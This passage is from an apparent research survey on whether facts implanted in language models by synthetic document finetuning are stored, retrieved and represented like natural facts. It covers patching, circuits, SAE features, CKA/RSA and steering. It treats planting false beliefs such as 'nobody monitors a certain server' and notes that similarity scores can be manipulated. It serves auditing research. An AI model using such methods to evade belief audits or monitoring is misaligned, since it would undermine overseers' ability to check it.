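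| Qwen-2.5-7B, STaRK-Prime | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.504 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, STaRK-Prime | 0.986 | 0.182 | 0.458 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, STaRK-MAG | 0.991 | 0.046 | 0.286 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, STaRK-MAG | 0.975 | 0.072 | 0.222 |

Moving activations from early or late layers into middle ones worked best. Dai and colleagues conclude that the middle layers do the two-step reasoning, and that fine-tuning often leaves the new fact where those layers don't read it. To find the drug, the model must have "IGFBP3" ready when it starts the second step, so a link from "embryo" to IGFBP3 that only becomes available at a late layer comes too late. Training then does little to fix this, because once the model answers the single-fact questions correctly, the loss is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

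The researchers tracked individual facts during training and saw some of them spread. Among the LLaMA runs that eventually succeeded on the two-step question, when the model first memorised the facts, 73% already had a move that fully restored the answer, but only 12% could answer without one.

The figure of 0.440 needs some care because the best move is chosen with hindsight. A question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and a 28-layer model has 784 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.05% chance of producing the right answer by luck, 784 attempts would recover about 32% of the questions. Neighbouring pairs behave alike, so the number of independent chances is much smaller than 784, but still more than one. As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted activations from an unrelated question, which raised accuracy from 0.078 to only 0.150. However, the control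 kept each activation at its original layer, so it had 28 attempts per question instead of 784.

Other results suggest that luck explains only part of the gain. In a set of failed runs with the 7B Qwen model, moving the entity's activations recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% for a random token. The map of useful layers was similar, with a correlation of 0.80, when the activations came from a single-fact question instead of the two-step one. The best evidence comes from an experiment that fixed the pair of layers in advance. The researchers added a term to the training loss that pulls the entity's activations at a middle layer towards those at a later one. Two-step accuracy in the smallest Qwen model rose from 0.085 to 0.166 without patching.

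The gap between recalling a fact and using it is real, but it may not be specific to implanted facts. Dai and colleagues did not run self-patching on facts from pretraining. They cite *Hopping too late*, a study by Biran and colleagues on the limits of language models on multi-step questions in general, so natural facts may be hard to use in the same way.

The training also differed from SDF. These models were trained on short questions and answers, with the loss computed only on the answer, whereas SDF uses thousands of varied documents that spell out what follows from the fact. Facts implanted with SDF already generalise fairly well in behaviour. Letting a model write out its reasoning also narrows the gap, and raised the 7B Qwen model's two-step accuracy from 0.124 to 0.390. A shallow location is therefore a bigger problem when a model has to use an implanted fact without writing out its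 reasoning.

### Circuits that change during training

Some researchers trace a whole network of parts instead of a single place. A knowledge circuit is a set of attention heads and feedforward networks, with the connections between them, that can reproduce most of the model's performance on some facts by itself. To find one, researchers score each connection by roughly

(*z*′ − *z*) · *g*

where *z* is the sending part's output on the original prompt, *z*′ is its output on an altered prompt, and *g* is how sensitive the loss is to changes at the receiving end. They keep the connections with the largest scores.

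Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, followed such circuits while models of up to 1.3 billion parameters learned invented biographies. The circuits formed quickly and then stabilized. The middle and deeper layers first developed heads that extract the answer, and the lower layers later improved their representation of the subject. The result resembles the standard account of recall, although Ou and colleagues did not compare these circuits with those for facts the models already knew. The order suggests that stopping training early may leave an implanted fact with extraction heads in place but a poor representation of its subject.

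Circuits for new facts about familiar people also performed better throughout than those for facts about new people. So a model may integrate an implanted fact about cakes, a familiar topic, more easily than one about an invented company.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, found much less stability. They continued training three models on recent versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia articles. They then extracted circuits from the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 16 prompts that asked for a country's head of state. After a single pass through the articles, most of the connections in the original circuit had been replaced, and the overlap with the original kept shrinking.

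The measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 50,000 connections each that share half of them have a similarity of only one third (25,000/75,000). A tiny change in score can also remove a connection near the cutoff from a circuit, so some of the change in connections may matter little.

The two studies' findings are partly compatible. Ou and colleagues compared each circuit with the final one, while Mousavi and colleagues compared it with the original, and a circuit can settle into a new form while moving away from the old one. But the findings differ on whether learning lasts. Recall grew steadily in the circuits Ou and colleagues studied, while Mousavi and colleagues saw it rise and then fall, so a fact's location at one checkpoint may not be the same at the next. In one run by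 Mousavi and colleagues, with 100 passes through the 100 main articles, the model's score on factual questions peaked at 37% to 38% within five passes and then fell to between 20% and 23%.

Circuit turnover does not by itself show that a fact was implanted. The prompts about heads of state included long-serving ones, such as Emperor Naruhito of Japan and President Mattarella of Italy, whom the model had probably learned about in its original training, so its circuits for natural facts were changing as well. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that the circuits for tasks such as arithmetic and judging the sentiment of a sentence also moved when researchers fine-tuned two larger models in the ordinary way. To compare an implanted fact with a natural one, researchers should trace both in the same fine-tuned model. Tracing the natural fact in the original model would mix the effect of implanting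 with the effect of any further training.

### Natural facts that models can't build on

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) divide natural facts into active facts, which support further learning, and inert facts, which the model can only recall.

One test builds new relations on old ones. A model has already learned that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia. Researchers assign each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then train the model on statements that pair places with animals, set in a made-up novel, without mentioning continents. If the model has learned that Paris goes with the crab, it should infer that Munich does too, which it can only do by using what it already learned about where Munich is.

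Before this training, Mehri and Schütze measured how easily a linear probe could read each fact's answer from the activation at the subject's last token, for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's accuracy on a relation had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with later success on the new relation. The correlation was weaker for how well the model recalled the original facts, at 0.63 to 0.74, and much of it came from relations that were both well recalled and easy to probe. The models' mistakes fitted the same explanation. When a model chose the wrong animal, the researchers credited the error to whichever of several explanations had predicted that choice, splitting the credit equally if more than one had. The probe's top three answers for each place received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers.

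An implanted fact that a model can recall but not use may still resemble natural facts with the same limitation, so researchers should compare it with natural facts from the same relation.

The method also allows a direct test that these experiments did not include. Researchers could implant the claim that an invented town is in Europe, teach the model the animals for real places only, and ask for the invented town's animal. If the model answers "crab" as often as it does for real European towns left out of the animal training, the implant is as usable as the natural facts. Researchers could run a similar test with less compute by training the probe to predict continents from the model's activations for real towns, then applying it to the invented one.

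### Locating a fact and editing it

A more serious objection is that a traced location may be weak evidence of where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the natural assumption that the best way to change a fact is to edit the layer where tracing locates it.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* suggested that facts are best edited where they are stored. On average, causal tracing pointed to the middle layers at the subject's last token, and ROME edits also worked best there. Hase and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results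 raised this to only 94.8%.

The edits mostly worked wherever the researchers made them, including for many facts that tracing had placed elsewhere. ROME reached an average score of 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. They also made the editing task more like tracing by requiring the edit to restore the true answer when noise was added to the subject. Tracing then predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

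One possible explanation is that an edit can override the old fact without removing it. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 points to the score for "Paris" when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and an edit at layer 6 leads the model to add 8 points to the score for "New York". The model now answers "New York", but layer 17 still adds 3 points to "Paris".

A change in the model's answers after an implant doesn't show that the training reached the place where the old fact was stored. The old fact could remain intact there, which might help explain why some models return to it when challenged. Weight editors also match the location of natural facts less well than their design suggests, because they target the layers where facts are stored on average, and tracing places many individual facts outside those layers.

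Despite this objection, tracing is useful for comparing implanted and natural facts. If researchers trace both in the same way, a difference in the results is a difference in how the model retrieves them. But they should describe it as a difference in retrieval, not in where the facts are stored.

### Do natural facts share a location?

The comparison is again with natural facts, whose locations vary so much that this test is fairly easy to pass. ROME and a related editor change layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers, but Hase and colleagues found many of the 652 facts they studied outside that range, including at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. A single implanted fact that peaks at layer 17 is therefore not unusual.

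Implants can still stand out as a group. In an invented example, 15% of matched natural facts peak at layer 16 or later, so we would expect three of 20 implants to do so, but nine do. A random sample of 20 natural facts would include nine or more about once in 750 tries, so the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. This calculation assumes that the implants are independent of one another, which is doubtful if they all come from a single training run.

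None of the experiments described here made this comparison for facts implanted by SDF, though it wouldn't be hard to do. Researchers would need a few dozen implanted facts with short answers, natural facts matched for topic and for the model's confidence, and some implanted truths as a further control. They should also repeat the tracing at several checkpoints.

### What a match or a mismatch means

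If implanted facts pass the test, the model probably retrieves them with the same mechanisms as natural ones. This is useful to know when testing an interpretability method that reads or changes activations at a particular site, such as the subject's last token. It is much weaker evidence that the model believes the facts. A model could plausibly use the same mechanisms to recall that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without treating this as true of the real world.

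A match in location is also easy to produce deliberately, because an editing method can write a fact into any chosen layer, but the results are often shallow. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* gives the example of using ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. In its broader tests, ROME's edits scored much worse on reversed questions and questions that used a synonym than on the original wording. A fact can therefore be stored in the right place without being represented like natural knowledge.

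Implanted facts don't strictly need to be stored and retrieved in the same places as natural facts, since natural facts are themselves widely spread. But a consistent mismatch across a group of implants is informative, and what it implies depends on the kind of mismatch. If the implants rely mainly on recall at the last token, a method that inspects activations at the subject could miss them and still work well on natural facts. If they sit in layers that multi-step reasoning doesn't reach, the model may be able to state a fact but fail to act on it.

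A difference in where implanted and natural facts are stored and retrieved would matter most for an implant meant to simulate a real belief. A model trained on the claim that nobody monitors a certain server might repeat the claim when asked, but not use it when choosing what to run there. For such an implant, two-step questions that combine the implanted fact with natural ones are a better first check than tracing. If the model answers them as well as it answers questions that combine two natural facts, the exact layer hardly matters. If it doesn't, self-patching can help show whether the implanted fact is missing or is present but not retrieved.

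## Overlap in dictionary features and scores of representational similarity

A model can process an implanted fact and a natural one in the same layers while its activations there hold different information. Researchers can compare these activations as a whole, instead of along one probe's direction, in two ways. They can count the dictionary features that both facts activate, or they can score how similar the two sets of activations are in their overall geometry.

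### Counting shared features

A feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is active on a statement if its activation is above zero. The overlap between two facts is the Jaccard similarity of their active features, which is the number of features active for both divided by the number active for either.

Suppose the cake implant activates 40 features and a natural baking fact activates 36, with 24 in common. Together they activate 40 + 36 − 24 = 52 different features, so the overlap is 24/52, or 0.46.

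We can't interpret that number until we know how much natural facts overlap with one another. Two sentences share features simply because they are both about baking or use the same chat format. The invented figures below include a baseline for comparison with the implant.

| Pair of statements | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two natural truths about baking | 0.48 |
| A natural truth and a natural falsehood about baking | 0.45 |
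| Two natural truths on unrelated topics | 0.15 |
| The cake implant and a natural truth about baking | 0.46 |

In this example, the implant resembles an ordinary baking fact, but so does a plain falsehood about baking. Most of the active features reflect topic and wording, so whether a claim is true barely affects the overlap. If the implant also activated one feature for false claims, its overlap would fall only from 24/52 (0.46) to 24/53 (0.45). A researcher who wants to know whether the model represents the implant as false should therefore check which features differ, as well as how many.

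The count also gives every active feature the same weight, whether its strength is 0.1 or 30. One remedy is to add up the smaller of each feature's two strengths and divide by the sum of the larger ones, which gives weak features little influence.

Some evidence suggests that overlap is a poor measure of meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared the sets of features that different texts activate. Overlap between these sets matched human judgements of how concepts relate, but less well than the cosine similarity of the raw activations did. When the researchers changed a text's meaning in controlled ways, the amount of change in the active features did not correspond to how much people thought the concepts had changed. They call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, a trivial difference between two statements could modestly reduce overlap, and overlap could remain high despite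 an important difference.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Most publicly available SAEs were trained on models with no implanted knowledge. If the implant adds a direction that the dictionary lacks, that direction can end up in the reconstruction error (the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture), which the overlap count doesn't include.

For example, suppose a dictionary contains only the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A natural fact has the activation (3, 2, 0) and an implanted fact has (3, 2, 4). The dictionary describes both as 3 of the first feature and 2 of the second, so their overlap is 1. The difference, a component of length 4, is in the implanted fact's reconstruction error.

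Researchers can check for this by comparing the dictionary's error on implants with its error on matched natural facts, or by training a probe on the errors alone. They could also train a new dictionary on the model after the implant. But dictionaries are trained mostly on general text, so a new one is unlikely to learn a feature for one claim about ovens unless that text mentions the claim often.

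### Features in the adversarial probe

Slocum and colleagues came closest to examining implanted facts with a dictionary. To find out what the adversarial probe had used to identify false implants in Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a difference-of-means version of it on all 60 topics and took the dot product of its direction with every direction in an SAE's dictionary. A feature with a positive score points towards what the probe classifies as true, and one with a negative score points towards what it classifies as false. They then read the texts that activated each of the 20 features with the largest scores.

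| What activates the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history, such as Toronto being Canada's capital | −0.36 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsubstantiated claims | −0.29 |
| "What if" scenarios that defy physics, such as a snail crawling around the moon | −0.26 |
| Statistical normality and membership of a majority | +0.34 |
| Classification labels, especially "true" and "false" | +0.33 |
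| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.31 |

The classification feature is unsurprising in a probe trained to classify. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the features for normality and caution reflect the surprised tone of the synthetic documents, which need not involve doubt. The feature for hypothetical scenarios is more worrying. They suggest that the model may represent some implanted falsehoods the way it represents hypotheticals, which would let it reason fluently about a 450°F oven without treating the temperature as real.

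The features for false claims could appear in this probe even if the model believed every implant, although they look like the best evidence of disbelief. Suppose a feature has strength 3 on any answer the model considers false and 0 on the rest. If the model believes all its implants, the feature is active on the wrong answers for the 40 topics without a false implant and on the correct answers for the 20 topics with one. Its average strength is 3 × 40/60 = 2 on answers labelled false and 3 × 20/60 = 1 on answers labelled true. The feature still gets a negative score because ordinary falsehoods outnumber the implanted ones.

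This analysis shows which features resemble a probe direction that separates two averages across 60 topics. It doesn't measure overlap, because it doesn't show which features are active when the model reads that cakes bake at 450°F, or how many of them are also active for a matched natural fact. A probe can separate two statements even when their overlap is 1, because both can activate exactly the same features at different strengths.

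The scores also lack a baseline. If the directions all have unit length, the scores are cosines. This model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and among 100,000 random directions in that space, the largest cosine with a given probe would be about 0.07. But if the activations and features mostly occupy about 100 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.4, which is higher than any score in the table. Repeating the analysis with probes trained on shuffled labels would show how large the scores get by chance.

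Researchers could easily run a direct test on the same model by measuring how often each feature for false claims or hypotheticals is active on false implants, true implants, natural falsehoods and natural truths. If a false-claim feature were active on 60% of natural falsehoods but only 5% of natural truths and 5% of false implants, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't mark the implants as false in this way.

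### The same model, a different dictionary

Feature overlap assumes that the features are real parts of the model's computation, which is doubtful if a second dictionary trained in the same way contains different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. An SAE has one set of directions for detecting features and another for reconstructing the activation. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same counterpart under both sets, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

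Dictionaries of about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear interpretations, so a researcher couldn't tell they were unshared by reading their explanations.

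Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the chance that each feature would reappear in another dictionary. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them also did much less damage than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to adjust for the difference in activity.

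The difference between the two studies' results probably comes more from the models and dictionaries than from the matching method. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried one-to-one matching and got nearly the same matches. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share fewer features, and that the type of SAE also affects the overlap.

Using two separately trained dictionaries can greatly lower an overlap score. Suppose each dictionary describes the same activation with 40 active features, and each feature has a 42% chance of having a counterpart in the other dictionary. About 17 features would match, so the activation's overlap with itself would be roughly 17/(80 − 17), or 0.27. With a 75% chance, it would be 30/50, or 0.60. The true figures would probably be somewhat higher, because frequently active features are more likely to be shared. Even so, a researcher who used one dictionary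 for a natural fact in the original model and a newly trained one for an implant in the edited model would find a large difference unrelated to the implant.

Using a single dictionary for both facts removes this error, but the score still depends on which dictionary the researcher trained and on its size. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), small dictionaries lack some features that larger ones contain, and some features in large dictionaries look like combinations of several from smaller ones. A small dictionary might represent 350°F and 450°F with one feature for oven temperatures, while a large one has a feature for each. Statements giving these two temperatures would then overlap more in the small dictionary.

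Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that fail to reappear lie in regions of the activation space that do recur from one dictionary to the next, and that each dictionary divides such a region differently. These features are therefore not just noise, but the regions are a safer unit of comparison than the individual features. For implanted facts, researchers could count only the stable features, or compare how much of each activation falls within each recurring region. They should also repeat the comparison with several dictionaries and report the spread of results.

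Stable features may still not be the ones the model uses. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested 200 SAE dictionaries on artificial data made from 256 known features. None recovered all 256. Across all the dictionaries, only 0.42% of the possible matches occurred, and the dictionaries used roughly 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained. Artificial data may be harder or easier for SAEs than a language model's activations, but the result is a reason to treat overlap as dependent on both the model and the dictionary.

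### Dictionaries that span two models

A crosscoder seems better suited to this comparison because it learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single strength for a given text but two directions, one for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. If the original model's direction has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to be new. If such a feature were active on an implanted fact, that would suggest that training had created a mechanism specific to that fact.

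Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these apparently new features are not new. They compared a base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of the concepts were present in the base model too. They trace this to two flaws in the way the crosscoder learns:

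- The training penalises the length of each direction. If a concept matters less in the original model, the cheapest solution may be to set its direction there to zero and leave the concept in the reconstruction error.
- The crosscoder may also describe a shared concept twice, using one feature for the fine-tuned model and a different combination of features for the original.

Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, largely solved both problems. One feature the improved crosscoder found in the chat model is active when a user states something false. A useful test would be to check whether a similar feature is active on implanted facts.

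The crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations, and an implant may often involve only old concepts. For example, a model that already has features for ovens, high temperatures and standard practice could represent the cake implant by combining them in a new way.

The dictionary also misses much of what fine-tuning changes. When Minder and colleagues used the crosscoder's features to convert base activations into chat ones, they closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over full responses. Transferring the reconstruction error instead, which is the part of the activations the features don't capture, closed slightly more. On the first nine tokens of a response, the features closed 78% and the error much less. Two facts can therefore match on every feature in the dictionary and still differ in ways that affect what the model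 writes.

### Two scores of overall geometry

Similarity scores don't need a dictionary. Researchers run *n* inputs through a network and put the activations in a table *X*, with a row for each input. They make a second table *Y*, from another layer or another network, with the same inputs in the same order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the score that has become standard, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting the average of each column, it is

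CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. An equivalent calculation is easier to picture. For each network, take the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives an *n* × *n* table of how alike the network makes them. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, and runs from 0 to 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also compares the relations among inputs. One common version uses the distances between them, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes:

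RSA(*X*, *Y*) = corr(‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖, ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖), taken over all pairs *i* < *j*

Researchers differ over which correlation to use in representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses Pearson correlation, while *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes RSA as comparing only the rank order of the distances. Suppose the distances between three facts are 3, 4 and 5 in one model, and 3, 4 and 7 in another. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, while the Pearson correlation is 0.96.

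| Change made to one of the two sets | Linear CKA | RSA with ranked distances |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting all the activations | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying them all by the same number | No effect | No effect |
| Adding the same vector to them all | No effect | No effect |
| Stretching one direction | Usually changes the score | Usually changes the score |
| Changing the distances but not their order | Usually changes the score | No effect |

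Two of these limitations matter for implanted facts. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, neither score reflects the change. Auditors used traces of this kind to identify a cake model from unrelated text.

The second problem is that reflection preserves distances. Suppose a claim and its denial differ only in a truth mark, which is +3 for one and −3 for the other. The claim is at +3 if the model believes the implant and −3 if it disbelieves it, with the denial at the opposite value. The distance between them is 6 either way, so a similarity score computed from claims and denials alone could be perfect for a fact that the model rejects. Adding the same ordinary truths and falsehoods to both sets helps, because a claim the model believes should lie nearer the truths.

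### The pairing problem

Both scores compare two representations of the same inputs. Each row of *X* must correspond to the same row of *Y*, so reordering the rows of only one table changes the result. An implanted fact and a natural fact are different inputs, so there is no obvious way to match them. If row 7 of one table is the claim about 450°F ovens, row 7 of the other could just as well be the boiling point of water or the capital of France.

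*Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024) describes this problem in an unrelated field, estimating a person's pulse from video. The paper uses CKA to compare one network's responses to two datasets, and warns that the mismatch between the datasets could introduce incidental differences and dilute the signal of interest.

One solution is to feed the same statements to two models. Comparing the model before and after the implant measures how much training changed it, and a successful implant should change something. If the original model represents "cakes bake at 450°F" as false and the edited model represents it as true, their activations for that statement should differ, so a very high similarity score might mean only that the implant failed.

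A better pair would be a model with the implant and a model that learned the same claim naturally. Researchers could train two small models from scratch, mixing the claim into the ordinary training data of one and implanting it in the other afterwards. They could then run both models on the same statements, and the score would measure how similarly the two represent the claim. They would also need to train several natural models from different random starting points to measure how similar natural models are to each other.

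The other solution uses one model and matches the statements by role. For each fact, researchers could write a plain claim, a paraphrase, a denial, a consequence and so on, in the same order. Row 3 is then the denial of an implanted fact in one table and the denial of a natural fact in the other. For a well-learned fact, the paraphrase should be close to the claim and the denial further away. If an implant is tied to a particular wording, its paraphrase may be as far from the claim as its denial is, and RSA would show the difference.

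Matching statements by role is less reliable when the statements in a role differ in other ways. For example, one fact may have a more obvious consequence than another. As with feature overlap, the score between an implanted fact and a natural one has to be compared with the scores between pairs of natural facts.

### One changed fact in a thousand inputs

Researchers usually compute these scores over large samples of text, so a single fact has almost no effect on them. The figures below come from a simple calculation in which one model represents 1,000 statements as random activations that vary equally along 100 dimensions, and a second model represents them identically apart from the change described.

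| Change in the second model | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| One statement's truth mark reverses, a change in one dimension of 100 | 0.99996 |
| An unrelated activation replaces one statement's activation | 0.998 |
| Unrelated activations replace those of 20 statements | 0.96 |
| One statement's activation moves extremely far away | 0.01 |

The first row matters most for belief. The model's belief about one claim has changed completely, but the score has moved by only four parts in 100,000. RSA has the same problem, because changing one statement affects only 999 of the 499,500 distances between pairs, or 0.2%.

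The last row is an exception that Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. Moving a single input far enough from the rest makes the score fall sharply, because its very large dot product dominates the table. They also cite work in which a few dominant inputs explained why the later layers of large networks had seemed so similar to one another. A low score could come from one outlying statement rather than a general difference, so researchers should check whether removing any single row changes the score.

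Using fewer statements gives each one more weight but introduces a different error, an upward bias in CKA. For two unrelated sets of random activations, the average CKA is about *p*/(*p* + *n*), where *p* is the number of equally varied dimensions and *n* is the number of inputs. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09, which is suitably close to zero. With only 20 inputs, it rises to 0.83, and if the activations varied equally along all 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, it would be 0.998. A comparison of 20 implanted facts with 20 natural ones could therefore produce a high score from unrelated activations. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this bias and a corrected version of the score, which any comparison of a few dozen facts should use.

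Another option is to replace the dot product with a measure that gives most weight to close neighbours. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which compared image models, found that such local versions of CKA were more sensitive to particular inputs than linear CKA. They might therefore detect a fact that had moved from one set of neighbours to another. But they also varied more from sample to sample, even when the sample size was increased from 10,000 images to 30,000.

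### Do the scores follow what a network does?

Even with good pairing and enough inputs, a similarity score may not reflect differences that matter to the network. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this by deleting principal components of BERT's activations, the directions along which the activations vary, starting with those of least variance. They counted the deletion as detectable once it changed a score by more than the usual difference between two networks trained from different random starting points. They also tracked how well a probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion.

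| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost most of its accuracy above chance by the time CKA detected a difference. Projection-weighted CCA, which finds the directions along which two sets of representations correlate best, was the most sensitive measure here, but it failed a different test by rating the same layer in two separately trained networks as less similar than any two layers within one network. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, was a reasonable compromise.

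CKA misses so much because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) attributes the difference between CKA and Procrustes to this extra squaring. Suppose two models' activations each have a variance of 100 along a direction that encodes topic and 1 along another that encodes truth, and that they match exactly on topic but not at all on truth. Their CKA is 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999. The closest equivalent based on Procrustes is 100/(100 + 1), or 0.99, which is still high but about a hundred times as far below 1. Researchers can measure whether truth accounts for so little of the variance in a given model before they choose a score.

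Similarity scores can also drop when nothing important has changed. Davari and colleagues proved that moving a group of inputs in one direction can lower CKA, even when the same linear classifier still separates that group from the rest by the same margin. SDF could have this effect if it moved all the implants together in a direction that later layers ignored. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicated, redundant or unevenly scaled features can lower both CKA and RSA between networks that otherwise align exactly. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows by calculation that adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA to at most about √(*k*/*P*), where *k* is the number of dimensions in the original signal and *P* is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs,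 that limit is about 0.1.

CKA scores are also easy to manipulate. Davari and colleagues trained networks to reach a chosen score, high or low, with little change in the networks' behavior. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports the same kind of manipulation across several layers at once. Training an implant to score well on CKA could therefore raise its score without changing how the model uses the fact.

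### Tests on edited facts

Researchers have used related methods on edited models, but mostly to measure how far the edit disturbed the model. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) compared models before and after weight editing and unlearning, using CKA and several other scores. In one 8-billion-parameter model, one of the other scores, which measures how much the model's predictions changed, rose from about 20 after one biology edit to about 172 after 1,000. These scores are useful for judging side effects, but they don't compare the new facts with naturally learned ones.

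*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examined geometry more directly, in small models trained on an artificial world whose entities were arranged in a ring. The models' activations formed a matching ring. After editing the weights, the researchers mapped the geometry again and tested the models on facts seen in training and facts they had to infer. Accuracy fell on both, and it fell further after edits that contradicted the rest of the artificial world than after edits that corrected a mistake. Like SDF, weight edits can therefore change a model's knowledge of the natural facts that researchers use as controls.

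*STEAM* (2025), which proposes an addition to weight editors, comes closest to a direct test. For example, an edit might move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to London. *STEAM* compared the model's representation of the edited fact at each layer with an anchor vector built from natural facts about London, such as the Thames flowing through it, and used the unedited Paris fact as a baseline. With the addition, the representation of the edited fact moved clearly towards the anchor in the layers after the edit.

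This compares an implant with natural knowledge in only one respect. A representation close to the anchor contains "London", which a model needs to give the new answer whether or not it believes that answer. The method also trains the edit to approach the anchor, so high similarity partly confirms that the training worked. It would help to know how close an ordinary London fact comes to the anchor when that fact wasn't used to build the anchor.

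No published study appears to have measured either feature overlap or representational similarity between SDF implants and matched natural facts. The experiment would require few resources. The model from the adversarial-probe experiment would be a good starting point. Researchers could train several dictionaries on it after implanting the facts, and compute the similarity scores on statements matched by role.

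High feature overlap and high similarity scores aren't strictly necessary, since natural facts also differ from one another in their features and geometry. They aren't sufficient either, because an implant can easily score well by accident. The individual features are likely to be the most informative part of the comparison. If an auditing method searches a dictionary for suspicious features, researchers should check that their implant doesn't activate a feature for conspiracy theories or surprising claims more often than matched natural facts do.

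## Whether implanted and natural facts respond alike to steering

In a steering test, researchers shift a model's activations in a chosen direction and measure how its answer changes. Unlike feature counts and similarity scores, which describe activations without changing them, this test can show which parts of an activation the answer depends on. If a model represents an implanted fact the way it represents natural ones, the same shift should affect its answers about both in the same way.

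### The dose-response criterion

Researchers add α*v* to the activation *h* at one layer, where *v* is a truth direction, such as one found with a difference-of-means probe, and α is the dose. A positive dose pushes the model towards "true" and a negative one towards "false". The researchers repeat this at many doses and record *p*(α), the probability that the model asserts the fact.

An implanted fact meets the criterion if steering with the same vector, at the same layer and doses, produces the same curve of *p*(α) − *p*(0) as it does for matched natural facts, within a margin chosen in advance.

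In the invented example below, the model initially asserts the cake implant and a natural baking fact with probability 0.95 each, so both have log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), of 2.94. Each unit of dose towards "false" lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for the natural fact and by 1 for the implant.

| Dose | Natural fact | Cake implant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| −2 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| −4 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
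| −6 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| −8 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Without steering, the implanted and natural facts look the same. At a steering dose of −4, the model still usually asserts the natural fact but has mostly stopped asserting the implanted one.

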